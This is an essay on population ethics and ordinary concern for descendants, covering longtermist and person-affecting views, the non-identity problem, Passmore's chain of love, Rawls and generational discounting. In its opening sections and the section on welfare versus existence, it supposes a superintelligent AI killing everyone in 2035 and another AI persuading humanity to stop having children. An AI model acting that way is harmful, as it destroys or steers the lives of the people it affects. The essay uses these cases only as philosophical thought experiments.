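# Concern for descendants and humanity's continuation in ordinary morality

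## Who is harmed if humanity ends: living people, later generations and possible people

Concern for descendants is the part of ordinary morality that extends beyond people now alive. It includes the care that parents and grandparents have for their own line, a vaguer goodwill towards later generations, and the wish that humanity continue to exist. Philosophers mostly discuss it within population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. It also bears on how bad a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence would be. Many people seem to accept neither of the two best-known ways of assessing such a catastrophe, which are to count only the living or to give nearly all the weight to the enormous number of possible future people.

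### One catastrophe, several losses

Suppose that in 2035 an AI system far more capable than any human kills everyone on Earth within a week. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses a very similar case, without thinking it likely, and distinguishes the process of "Going Extinct" from the condition of "Being Extinct" that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible, but people disagree about whether being extinct makes things any worse. Separating the losses helps to answer that question.

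- The remaining years of the people killed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average at about 40 years, which for eight billion people comes to some 320 billion years of life. Children lose most: a five-year-old might have had seventy years to come, her great-grandmother five. The pain and terror of the week belong here too.
- The lives of people who would have been born soon after. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, expect more than ten billion births this century. That is over a hundred million a year, so the decade after 2035 would have brought more than a billion people into the world.
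- The lives of everyone later. Greaves and her co-authors allow humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now. With ten billion people in each century, even that slim chance gives an expected number (the total weighted by its probability) of 100 trillion future people. Settling other star systems would push the figure up enormously.
- The end of humanity as something people value in itself, apart from the lives of its members.

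Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will still die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of how many good lives are still to come, while others think humanity is itself worth conserving. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, suspects that most people, when pressed, would not say that humanity is simply all the living humans. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate body, which stays the same while its members come and go. Torres adds that other things would be lost with humanity, such as art, unfinished science and the memory of the dead.

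### What the present-person and longtermist views count

The present-person view counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom adopts it in his paper, calling it the "person-affecting perspective", and contrasts it with an impersonal perspective that includes all possible future generations. On the present-person view, the only direct harms of a catastrophe that ends humanity are the remaining years that living people lose and whatever they suffer in the process. The unborn matter only insofar as their absence affects the living. If a thirty-year-old woman had hoped for children, her loss counts, but the lives those children would have had do not.

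Longtermists hold that most of what is at stake in human extinction is the very large number of possible future lives. Greaves and colleagues argue that the future could be vast and that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. To support the second claim, they offer a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear that one should save the two. If timing does not matter, present and future lives can be compared by number, and eight billion deaths are less than a hundredth of one percent of 100 trillion lives. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be far worse than the painful deaths of billions. Singer seems to have since moved away from this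 view. A longtermist may also mourn humanity as such, but the number of lives is enough to support the conclusion.

The longtermist view of extinction needs more than its two premises about size and time. It also requires that a good life which never happens is a loss. *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Lucia and Leo, who never meet but would have had a happy child, Linda, if they had. Linda is a merely possible person, one whose existence depends on what people do now. Whether the world would have been better with her in it is among the most disputed questions in the field. Someone can deny that it would have been and still care a great deal about the far future. Greaves and colleagues argue that such people should, since AI systems or a changed climate could have lasting effects on whoever does live. Their "strong longtermism", the claim that in many situations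 long-run impact is the most important feature of an action, is therefore broader than the longtermist view of extinction.

If humanity ended in 2035, the present-person view would leave out the billion or so people who would have been born in the next ten years. The longtermist view would count them, but no more than any other billion, so they would be a tiny share of the total. Yet they include the children and grandchildren of people who are already alive, and if ordinary concern for descendants is for anyone in particular, it is presumably for them.

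### Person-affecting views that go beyond the living

Bostrom's label "person-affecting" can mislead, because other philosophers use it for a family of theories, several of which count people who are not yet alive. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines these as views on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists, whether they actually exist, or whether they would exist whatever anyone chose. Each theory treats some people as "extra", and their welfare does not matter in the same way as everyone else's.

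Suppose a catastrophe in 2035 kills a girl born in 2030. Presentists, who hold the present-person view, leave out all future people, so they would exclude her from an assessment made in 2026 but include her in one made in 2031. Actualists leave out only people who never exist, so they include her. Comparativists compare two outcomes and leave out anyone who exists in only one of them. If the worlds with and without the catastrophe are the same until 2035, she exists in both and counts, but a boy who would have been born in 2040 does not. At a hundred million births a year, about 900 million people would, like the girl, be born between the 2026 assessment and the catastrophe, so the choice of theory matters even for a catastrophe only nine years away.

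Necessitarians count only the people who will exist whatever the agent chooses. Shulman (2019) explains in *Person affecting views may be dominated* that almost any action soon changes which people are born, through chains of tiny effects on who meets whom and when. Hardly anyone born in 2030 would exist regardless of which AI policy a government picked in 2026, so the view excludes nearly all of them when judging that choice. The philosopher Michael Plant concluded that, roughly, the well-being of future beings does not count on such a view. Shulman thinks this conclusion is too quick. If technology lets some people now alive live for an extremely long time, they have a very large stake in the far future, and necessitarians count them because they already exist. The same applies to the present-person view, which counts only people alive now but does not limit how far into the future their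 interests extend. Bostrom's calculations about the timing of advanced AI depend on this.

### The non-identity problem

The effect of our choices on which people are born causes a more general difficulty, even when humanity survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community must choose between conserving its natural resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for everyone over the next two centuries. After that, life is much worse than it would have been under conservation, although still worth living.

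Depletion seems wrong, but it is hard to identify anyone it wrongs. The two policies lead people to different jobs and towns, where they meet different partners, and even a couple who would have met under either policy will conceive at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm. After two centuries, the people living under depletion would never have existed under conservation, so they cannot complain that depletion made them worse off. If "what is bad must be bad for someone", which Parfit called the person-affecting intuition, then depletion is not bad. But Parfit thought, as most people do, that so great a drop in the quality of life must give some moral reason against depletion. The conflict between that judgment and the argument is the non-identity problem.

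A total utilitarian avoids this problem by adding up people's well-being regardless of who they are. But this leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. Some person-affecting theorists instead hold what Thornley calls "wide" views, which pair off the people in the two outcomes even when they are different individuals. A badly-off person in the depleted world then has a better-off counterpart in the conserved one, and the gap between them counts against depletion. This seems to capture why depletion is wrong, but it doesn't help with extinction, because pairing requires people in both outcomes and nobody exists after 2035 in one of them.

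### Wanting them to live well and wanting them to live

Depletion and extinction therefore call on different attitudes, though "caring about future generations" can refer to either. One is concern for the welfare of future people, which means wanting whoever lives later to live well. The other is concern for the existence of future people, which means wanting there to be later generations and seeing their absence as a loss in itself. A man who saves for the education of any grandchildren he may have shows the first concern. If he also keeps asking his daughter when she is going to have a baby, he shows the second. Another man might save just as carefully but feel no loss if no grandchildren came.

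A person can consistently care about how well people's lives go without seeing a reason to create more happy people. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. Promises work in much the same way, since anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Jan Narveson's slogan for this attitude is that people are in favour of making people happy and neutral about making happy people. The attitude is compatible with strong duties to later generations, given that there will be some, and with objecting to the creation of miserable lives, since a miserable person, once they exist, has good reason to complain.

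A milder version of the AI case separates the two concerns. Torres imagines an AI system that kills no one but persuades everybody, by good arguments and without coercion, to stop having children, so that humanity fades out over 120 years. Narveson would see nothing bad in people freely making that choice. Someone concerned only with welfare need not object either, provided the last generation is looked after. But Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

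In longtermist accounting, the distinction between concern for future people's welfare and concern for humanity's continuation more or less disappears. Greaves, reviewing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), writes that lowering the well-being of all future people by one part in ten million, or raising the chance of imminent extinction by the same amount, is roughly as bad for total welfare as an event that wipes out a tenth of the population over the next century. Someone who cares only about future people's welfare, and not about whether humanity continues, would treat those two changes quite differently. Scheffler's book combines the two concerns in another way, by describing a wish for the chain of generations to persist under conditions in which people can flourish. That may well be what most people want, but a survey answer in favour of "protecting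 future generations" or a vote for a carbon tax is compatible with either concern on its own.

### Three things "common sense" can mean

Common-sense morality consists of the moral judgments and priorities most people hold before they adopt any theory. These are hard to identify because what people say, what they do and what they would endorse on reflection can all differ.

What people say depends partly on how they interpret the question. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, tlevin (2022) describes a conversation with a student who said that what mattered was children going hungry today, "not hypothetical future people". After hearing an example meant to show that such people matter, the student seemed pretty convinced. This is one conversation, told by the person doing the persuading, but it shows how lightly someone can hold a view that sounds like a principle.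 Bostrom mentions other influences on people's answers. An old person who would personally benefit from getting advanced AI quickly may ask for caution for the sake of a beloved grandchild. People also disagree about the facts, and some adjust their answers to sound respectable.

Behaviour is not much easier to interpret. Thornley describes a donor with $4,500 who can either save a child from malaria, adding about 70 years of life, or raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives, the second gift adds about 700 years of life in expectation. Many donors would surely pick the child. They might do so because merely possible people do not count for them, because they distrust a probability that small, or because they never considered the comparison. People also do not always act on what they believe. Bostrom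 gives the example of a swimmer who has resolved to go in and then balks at the cold water. A society could similarly put off costly precautions for years while sincerely thinking them worthwhile.

The views people would endorse after reflection have a better claim to be their considered morality than their unreflective views do, but they are harder to observe. Reflection can correct plain failures of feeling. Torres notes that the difference between three deaths and four feels much larger than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724, though each is one person, and suggests breaking a large number into smaller ones until it registers. Hardly anyone would defend this numbness once they had noticed it. But reflection can also make people less willing to count every future life equally. Someone who has just agreed to do so may learn that total utilitarianism would require everyone alive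 to accept a life barely worth living in return for less than a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of a long and good future. Some will then take back part of what they agreed to, and their final view may depend on which example they heard last.

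## Care for children and grandchildren

People's love for their own children depends much less on which example they heard last. Parents who have never thought about population ethics pay for a daughter's education, worry about the town she will grow up in, and want her life to go well after they have died. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit treats this concern as part of commonsense morality, which holds that people ought to give special weight to their children's welfare and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren's. If this love extends well into the future, ordinary people may have a large stake in that future without holding any theory about merely possible lives.

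How far into the future this care extends depends partly on lifespans. The Icelandic writer Andri Snær Magnason asks people to calculate the latest year in which someone they will love could still be alive. *Intimate Time* (2020), a blog post, does this calculation for its author, who was about to turn 34 and had a young cousin, Juliet, born in 2016. If Juliet has a baby at 30, the author will be about 60 and can expect to know and love that baby, who would turn 100 in 2146.

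The exercise works without anyone living to 100. A girl born in 2026 will turn 75 in 2101. If she has a son at 30, he will turn 85 in 2141. If her parents are 30 now, they will be 60 when he is born and may know him for twenty years or more. So people in their thirties today can reasonably expect to love somebody who will be alive in 2140.

Maya's son has no face yet, but his grandparents know that he will have one in thirty years, and they can already save, vote and plan with him in mind. This matters because some philosophers doubt that anyone can care about future people at all. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* (2019) recounts Norman Care's 1982 argument that love needs a particular person as its object and that future people are faceless. If somebody claimed to love them, Care would look for another explanation, and he suggested a drug.

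### Passmore's chain of love

John Passmore, an Australian philosopher, had accepted part of Care's point eight years earlier, in *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974). People do not love their grandchildren's grandchildren, he wrote, because they "cannot love what they do not know". He thought that concern reaches those remote descendants anyway, along what he called a chain of love. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

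1. People love their children and grandchildren, whom they know.
2. To love someone is, in part, to want the things that matter most to that person to go well.
3. The grandchildren will probably have grandchildren of their own, and love them just as much.
4. So people who love their grandchildren have a reason to want those later grandchildren to exist and to flourish, although they will never meet them.
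5. The same is true of every generation, so the chain has no last link as long as people go on having children.

One way to understand how care for children protects the distant future is as a relay, in which each generation looks after the next and leaves later generations to its successors. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* defends a version of this under the name "leaving the earth no worse". Nobody has to make heroic sacrifices or think about the year 2500, and each generation knows better than its ancestors did what its own children will need.

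If each generation cares only about how its own children will fare, it may not prevent a harm that skips generations. Suppose a tank of poisonous waste, buried today, will start to leak in 2150. Neither this generation nor the next would have a reason to dig it up. They would have a reason if concern for a person included concern for whomever that person loves. Maya's son may have a granddaughter born in 2116, who would be 34 when the tank leaks. Maya's parents will never meet her, but they will love her grandfather, who will be frightened for her. If the tank is cheap to repair now and very expensive to repair later, they should repair it now, for his sake.

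Ernest Partridge, an environmental philosopher, objected that this concern weakens with each generation, since parents generally love a child more than a grandchild, and so on down, until almost nothing remains within a few generations. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* replies that concern for the next generation does not have to reach any further, so it cannot fade. That is true of the relay but not of the tank, where concern has to reach distant generations directly. In such cases, how much concern the chain supports depends on how steeply love declines from one generation to the next.

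### Rawls's family lines

Passmore was describing what people feel, and John Rawls needed something similar for a theory of what people owe each other. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would agree to if they bargained without knowing their own wealth, talents or generation. Everyone in this "original position" pursues their own interests, but their ignorance keeps the bargain fair.

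Not knowing when they live does not lead the bargainers in the original position to save for later generations. As Brandstedt (2016) explains in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, they know that they are contemporaries. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the bargainers decide can change that. Later generations can give them nothing in return. So the bargainers do best by saving nothing, whichever generation theirs is.

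Rawls avoided this problem by assuming that the bargainers represent family lines, with "ties of sentiment between successive generations", and care at least about their nearest descendants. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, objected to this assumption. He asked why the bargainers may care about their families but not about other groups they belong to, and why they may care about two generations but not three. He also noticed that people who love only their children and grandchildren could agree to save just enough for those two generations. This is inadequate for natural resources, which may last two generations and run out in the third, though it might look adequate for capital, which each generation adds to and hands on.

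An obvious reply is that the children will love their own children, so serving their interests means serving the whole line. Hubin thinks this reply has much in its favor, but that Rawls can't use it. If the bargainers may consider what their children will care about in real life, they may also consider what they themselves will care about, and then Rawls doesn't need to assume that they love their children. Even a purely selfish bargainer knows that he may turn out to be a parent. He loses relatively little if he agrees to save and has no children, but if he refuses and does have children, his extra wealth will be a "small and bitter compensation" for the barren world they inherit.

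Hubin's contract protects only the next generation or two, because he thinks that people do not identify with descendants much further off. Extending the reasoning to later generations would show at most that they *ought* to. This seems to be his main disagreement with Passmore. A selfish bargainer counts only the concerns he will actually have, but a mother who realises that her daughter's happiness will depend on a grandchild's has a reason to widen her concern, even if she has not yet done so. Passmore's argument is stronger as an account of what love gives people reason to care about than as a prediction of what they will feel.

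Rawls later dropped the family assumption. In his new account, which Picchio (2024) discusses in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, the correct savings principle is the one that any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow. The bargainers can assume that their predecessors followed whatever rule they now adopt, so they expect to receive as well as give, and they don't need to care about one another. Hubin had pointed to a repair of this kind in 1976. It fits the theory better, since Rawls assumes that the bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare, and the family assumption had built in much of the concern for successors that he wanted the agreement to produce. The first generation still saves without inheriting anything, an objection that Picchio tries to answer.

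Rawls's revision shows the appeal of a duty that holds whether or not anyone feels love, though it does not show that parents love their children any less than he had supposed. Grey (1996), in *Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity*, objects that on Passmore's view people owe nothing to "unlovable futures". The present generation could bring about a society it would find thoroughly repellent, and Passmore would struggle to explain why that was wrong. He has a partial answer, because the members of that society will presumably have parents and grandparents who love them, however strange they would seem to people today. But a principle of justice does not need to appeal to that love. Both of Rawls's accounts, however, cover only what to leave to one's successors and give no reason to have any.

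### Who the descendants would be

Most discussions of the chain of love are about slow harms, such as pollution or resource depletion. If a catastrophe is sudden, its date determines which descendants are in danger. The table shows Maya's family, with thirty years between generations, and what a 2026 assessment would count on the present-person view.

| Year everyone dies | Maya, born 2026 | Her son, born 2056 | His daughter, born 2086 | Counted in 2026 on the present-person view |
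|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | aged 9 | never born | never born | Maya, and about nine in ten of those killed |
| 2060 | aged 34 | aged 4 | never born | Maya, but not her son |
| 2100 | aged 74 | aged 44 | aged 14 | Maya's last few years |
| 2140 | already dead | aged 84 | aged 54 | almost nobody |

Unless medicine greatly lengthens human lives, almost no one alive today will be alive in 2140. The present-person view, which counts only people now alive, therefore gives almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe that year. Someone who cares about the grandchildren of today's children has a much stronger reason to prevent it, which the present-person view leaves out entirely.

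Limiting concern to people already alive makes a much smaller difference if the catastrophe comes within ten years. Nearly everyone at risk is already alive, including all the children of couples who have finished having children. The present-person view counts all of these people in full and gives the most weight to the young. Parents who fear for their nine-year-old in 2035 do not need a theory of future generations to explain their fear. The non-identity problem does not apply to their child, who exists regardless of what anyone decides now.

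The youngest children are an exception. At a steady birth rate, half of the people under 18 in 2035 will have been born after 2026, too late to be counted, compared with about a sixth in 2029. A couple expecting their first baby next spring would surely find this omission bizarre, but it affects only a minority of a catastrophe's victims.

A catastrophe in 2035 would also prevent the birth of Maya's son, which would be a loss to Maya and her parents. Love for Maya does not determine whether it would be a loss in any further sense. It is also unclear how much extra weight an assessment of living people's interests should give the young because of family love. Children love their parents and grandparents too, and Bostrom argues that this offsets the love their parents and grandparents have for them.

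### People without children

Partridge also objected that basing concern for future people on a chain of parental love would excuse the childless, who would have no reason to provide for anyone after them. That would be strange, and it doesn't match experience, since many childless people devote their careers to schools, forests or medical research.

The simplest reply is that family includes more than parents and their children. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, notes that for someone without children the next generation may consist of nephews and nieces. He uses "kinship" for whatever family relationships give people reason to favour one another, so the word need not imply a biological tie. The blogger who reached 2146 by way of a cousin had no children either. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* argues that having neighbours is enough. People without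 children can see that it is wrong to leave banana peel on a path where it endangers the people next door and whoever delivers their post.

These replies show that childless people can care about the future, but the neighbour example does so without relying on family love. The same is true of two striking cases that Partridge took from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In the famine of 1921, peasants in a starving village on the Volga refused to eat the grain they had stored for sowing, saying "We do not steal from the future." During the siege of Leningrad, large stores of edible seeds in a research institute went untouched while nearly a million people starved. Such conduct is rare, but it suggests that parental love is one of several sources of concern for later generations, which is a more modest claim than Passmore's chain might seem to imply.

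### Other people's children

People who love their own descendants can also be quite indifferent to everyone else's. For example, the chain of love gives a rich family worried about rising seas a reason to buy a house on a hill, but no reason to help pay for a sea wall.

Commonsense morality includes more than love for one's own family, and it limits what people may do to strangers for their family's or country's sake. Parfit imagines the American government resuming nuclear tests in the atmosphere and predicting several deaths from the fallout. Even if the government ought in general to put its own citizens first, he argues, it should not discount the deaths of foreigners and move the tests to the Indian Ocean. Partiality also makes less difference in catastrophes that would kill everyone, because people can then protect their own grandchildren only by protecting everybody's. Parents who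 care only about their own family would support the same precautions as people who care about everyone equally, at least where the danger to their family is large enough to justify their share of the cost.

Mogensen's more ambitious answer is that everyone now alive might share reasons to care about the next generation. Suppose two parents each have a child who is drowning, and a stranger is drowning too. The parents can save exactly two of the three, and only by working together. Neither parent has a reason of their own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet it seems clear that together they have most reason to save their two children. Mogensen extends this reasoning to the whole world community, from whose standpoint "there are no strangers", because every member of the next generation is somebody's child.

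The idea is attractive, but it works only if the group includes everyone. Zoya drowns because her parents are not on the shore. A government or an alliance of a few rich countries is in the position of Hiroko and Nadezhda, not of all humanity, and could use the same reasoning to favour its own members' children. Mogensen also leaves open whether eight billion people with no common way of making decisions can have reasons as a group. Justice Everywhere's *On our special relationship with future generations* instead argues that present people are responsible for the next generation in a way they are not responsible for strangers, because they bring it into existence and shape the lives it will lead. This responsibility extends to other people's children and has little to do with love.

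### When family lines merge

Over a longer period, it becomes hard to separate one's own descendants from other people's. Everyone has two parents and four grandparents, and the number of ancestors doubles with each generation back. A descendant of Maya's parents born in 2146, five generations after them, will have 32 ancestors in their generation if no relatives have married. The other 30 are probably strangers to Maya's parents today, living in other towns and perhaps on other continents, but they have the same family interest in how that descendant fares.

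A descendant born ten generations from now, in about three hundred years, will have 1,024 places in their family tree for ancestors from today's generation. After 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, there will be about 8.6 billion places, more than the number of people now alive, so the same ancestors must fill many of them. A family line that survives that long will usually have merged with a great many others. People mostly have children with someone who lives near them, so lines merge sooner within a town or a country than across the world. Concern for one's family in the distant future is therefore hard to separate from concern for a community, and eventually for something close to humanity.

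The merging of family lines affects who will be related to whom, but it does not prove that anyone cares. A person with 32 ancestors in one generation is only weakly connected to each. If nearly everyone alive in a thousand years will be a descendant, kinship no longer gives a reason to favour any of them over the rest. But merging does rule out a stable policy of looking after one's own line for centuries while neglecting all the others.

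The argument also has some force in the near term. The father of Maya's future son is probably a child now or will be born soon, and nobody knows who he is. Maya's parents therefore have a faint family reason to want her whole generation to grow up safe and decent.

### Whether love for children is a reason to have them

The hardest objection to the chain of love to answer is that each link requires someone to love. In Torres's case, where people freely stop having children and humanity fades out, no child need go without care. The chain would end, but it is not obvious that anyone would have failed to love.

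Some philosophers base duties to distant descendants on what living children are owed. Howarth (1992) argues for such a chain of duties in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, and Gheaus develops a related argument in detail in *The Chain of Love and Duty*. In Gheaus's version, every child has a right to adequate prospects in life, which for many people include the chance to raise children. But nobody can raise a child justly in a world that will be too poor or dangerous for that child to become a parent. So today's children have a claim to a world in which their children can have children, and the same reasoning applies to every later generation.

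Gheaus imagines the world becoming unfit for raising children at different times. If this happens just as one's daughter grows up, she loses something her parents enjoyed. If it happens a generation later, she can have children, but only by bringing them into a life in which they cannot justly have their own. If it happens later still, a later generation faces the same choice. Gheaus argues that in each case, parents who could have prevented this without unreasonable sacrifice have wronged a child who is alive now, but that parents have wronged nobody if no one could have prevented it.

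An engineered virus that made everyone permanently infertile but did no other harm would barely affect the health or lifespan of living people, but it would deprive today's children of the chance to become parents. Gheaus, in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, says that one might read the right to parent negatively, as protection from interference, or positively, as a claim to something more. Whoever released the virus would violate even the weaker, negative form of these children's right, because making them infertile is plainly interference.

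The argument from care for existing children does not apply if the living choose to let humanity end. If no child alive today ever wants children, nobody has deprived them of anything. Green House's *How ought we to think of our relationship to future generations* calls preventing the existence of all future people a grave crime, but says this does not condemn anyone for staying childless or having an abortion, because people make those decisions while human life goes on around them. This distinction is sensible, and it shows that caring about humanity's survival does not mean telling individuals to reproduce. But it assumes that the end of humanity would be terrible, and love for existing children is not enough to establish that.

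The grandparents Passmore describes hope that their grandchildren "will have grand-children to love", which suggests a wish for people to exist as well as for them to do well. But they hope for this on behalf of grandchildren they already know. Gheaus acknowledges how much depends on such ties. She imagines a world without childhood, in which each generation appears fully grown just as the previous one vanishes. If one of those generations used up everything and brought human life to an end, she writes, it would not have violated any obligation of justice.

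## Counting a few generations, or counting each less than the last

Someone who accepts Partridge's point that love weakens with each generation could count only the next few generations, or count every generation but give each less weight than the last. Both approaches count more people than the present-person view, and both seem to keep the interests of people in the distant future from deciding every moral question.

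### Stopping after a few generations

The best-known number of generations is seven. Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, which belongs to the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, has said that chiefs have a duty to consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come. At thirty years to a generation, that is about two centuries. He was describing the minimum that leaders must look ahead. Nothing in his statement implies that the eighth generation doesn't matter, so treating seven as a limit is a different principle.

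Seven generations is hard to defend as a limit. Suppose the seven generations born between 2026 and 2235 count in full and later ones count for nothing. Then a buried tank of waste poisoning a baby born in December 2235 would be as bad as poisoning a baby born tomorrow, but poisoning one born a month later would be no loss at all. Any other cut-off has the same problem.

Parfit argues that the difficulty of foreseeing effects beyond two hundred years is a reason to give less weight to doubtful predictions, but not to distant people. Some predictions about the distant future are fairly safe, and a death in 2300 is no less bad for having been hard to predict. A limit based on love, under which people count only those they might one day know, has a better rationale, but it depends on who is counting. A woman of twenty may live to know people who will be alive in 2150, but her grandfather will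 not.

The seven-generation limit also moves forward with time. By 2056 the babies of 2236 will fall within it, and people will have full reason to protect them. If the tank is cheap to repair now and very expensive to repair in 2056, people who leave it alone today do so knowing that their own children will wish they had repaired it.

### What declining weights add up to

Weights that decline gradually avoid the sudden drop. Let the present generation count as 1, and let *w*, the generational weight, be the importance of each generation relative to the one before. Children then count as *w*, grandchildren as *w*², and so on. If all generations are equally large and live equally well, and there is no last one, the later generations together count as

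*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*).

The formula works because everything after the first term is the whole series again, multiplied by *w*. If the total is *T*, then *T* = *w* + *wT*, and solving for *T* gives the formula.

With *w* = 0.5, the entire future counts as much as one generation. With 0.8 it counts as much as four, and with 0.9 as much as nine. A cut-off after seven generations would hardly matter at 0.5, because those seven contain more than 99% of the total, but at 0.9 it would leave out nearly half.

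The total is very sensitive to *w* when *w* is close to 1. It is 9 when *w* is 0.9, 19 when *w* is 0.95, and 99 when *w* is 0.99. Few people could tell by introspection whether they care 90% or 95% as much about one generation as about the one before it, so they can't work out from their feelings even roughly how much the future counts.

Economists usually work with annual rates instead. With thirty years to a generation, these convert as follows.

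| Annual rate at which welfare counts for less | Weight of the next generation | All later generations together |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| 1.5% | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 33 |

These rates apply to welfare and are easy to confuse with rates for money. The standard formula, which the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey published in 1928, is *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *r* is the discount rate for money or consumption, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Only *δ*, the rate of pure time preference, gives less weight to welfare because it comes later. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow tentatively put *δ* at about 1%. With *η* at 1.5 and growth at 1.2%, he got a discount rate of slightly under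 3%. Applying that 3% directly to welfare would count the future as 0.7 generations, while Arrow's *δ* implies 2.9.

The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who disagreed sharply about climate policy, used yearly rates of 1.5% and 0.1% respectively. Mogensen explains that Stern's rate represents the yearly chance that humanity dies out, not a lesser concern for later people. The 33 in the last row is therefore the number of later generations to expect if that chance is right, each counted in full.

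Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so discounting later welfare each year discriminates against the young as well as the unborn. At 3% a year, the life of a daughter born thirty years after her father counts for about 41% as much as his, even if both lives go equally well. Few fathers would accept that, so whatever makes people care less about remote descendants is probably not a general preference for welfare that comes sooner.

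### Arrow on how much one generation must give up

Arrow had a different reason for discounting. He agreed that, from an impartial standpoint, when people live makes no moral difference, but he thought equal treatment would demand too much. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and every unit it gives up yields a small benefit to each later generation forever. However much it has already given up, giving up one more unit would be a finite loss to it and would help infinitely many generations. Equal treatment would therefore require it to keep giving until it had almost nothing left.

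That case is artificial, so Arrow also considered one in which every generation can invest. In that case, if all generations count equally, the best share of income to save is 1/*η*. The estimates he relied on put *η* at 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two-thirds of its income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that each generation has a duty to treat all generations equally, but does not have to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. Scheffler had proposed that individuals may give their own interests extra weight, and Arrow applied this idea to generations.

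Parfit had already answered a version of this argument. He thought that if no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, people should say so directly, because a discount rate also affects choices in which the sacrifice is the same either way. Suppose that, for the same cost today, a government can prevent either an accident that would kill 1,000 people in 2056 or one that would kill 5,000 in 2256. A 1% annual discount rate would favor preventing the smaller accident, because each later death would count about a seventh as much as each earlier one, but a limit on sacrifice gives no reason for that choice.

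Arrow's permission also doesn't support weights that decline with each generation, because it lets the present generation put itself ahead of all later ones without putting the fourth generation ahead of the fifth.

### Mogensen's defence of discounting for kinship

Family ties could supply the missing reason, since they weaken from one generation to the next. Under what Mogensen calls discounting for kinship, the present generation may give its children's generation extra weight, its grandchildren's generation somewhat less, and so on. On this view, time matters only because it tracks how distantly people are related. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive *δ* that "has some traction", and Mogensen, in his talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, says that Arrow may have been the first to raise it.

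Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference because being born later does not make a person less deserving or less needy. Mogensen agrees that it doesn't, but he denies that partiality depends on such differences. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have lower moral status, and he doesn't expect strangers to share his preference. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, Kelleher (2017) argues that philosophers have attributed to economists a methodological commitment that economists can do without, and concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances.

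Parfit had no objection to caring less about grandchildren than about children, but he rejected using this to justify an ordinary discount rate. One of his reasons was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms, as in his case of a government that moves its nuclear tests so that the fallout kills foreigners. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that today's policies harm anyone a few centuries from now.

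The trolley case shows that ties can matter when people inflict harm. It gives weaker support to the view, which Parfit denied, that a government may count foreigners' deaths for less than its own citizens'.

Parfit also objected that an ordinary discount rate sets no lower limit on how little later generations count. He wrote that harm to our children should perhaps concern us more than harm to our grandchildren, but questioned whether the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. Kinship adds to the concern that people owe to everybody, so even when the tie has faded to nothing, a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts all of this but thinks it shows only that the annual rate must fall over time, and he sees nothing wrong with a falling rate.

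### The limits Mogensen concedes

The comparison with strangers rules out some discount rates that look ordinary. At 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as someone alive today. To justify that by kinship, people would have to value a benefit to one of their own over the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this requires "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

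Kinship also gives people no reason to discount anyone except their own descendants. This matters for climate policy because developing countries will suffer the worst harm and rich ones have the strongest duty to prevent it. A rich country can cut emissions, which helps people in poor countries later, or pay for clinics and clean water, which helps people there now. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg calculated that the money the Kyoto Protocol would cost rich countries could pay for basic health care, education, water and sanitation for everyone in the developing world. Most citizens of rich countries have no family tie to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the people alive now, and the appropriate discount rate for this choice is apparently zero.

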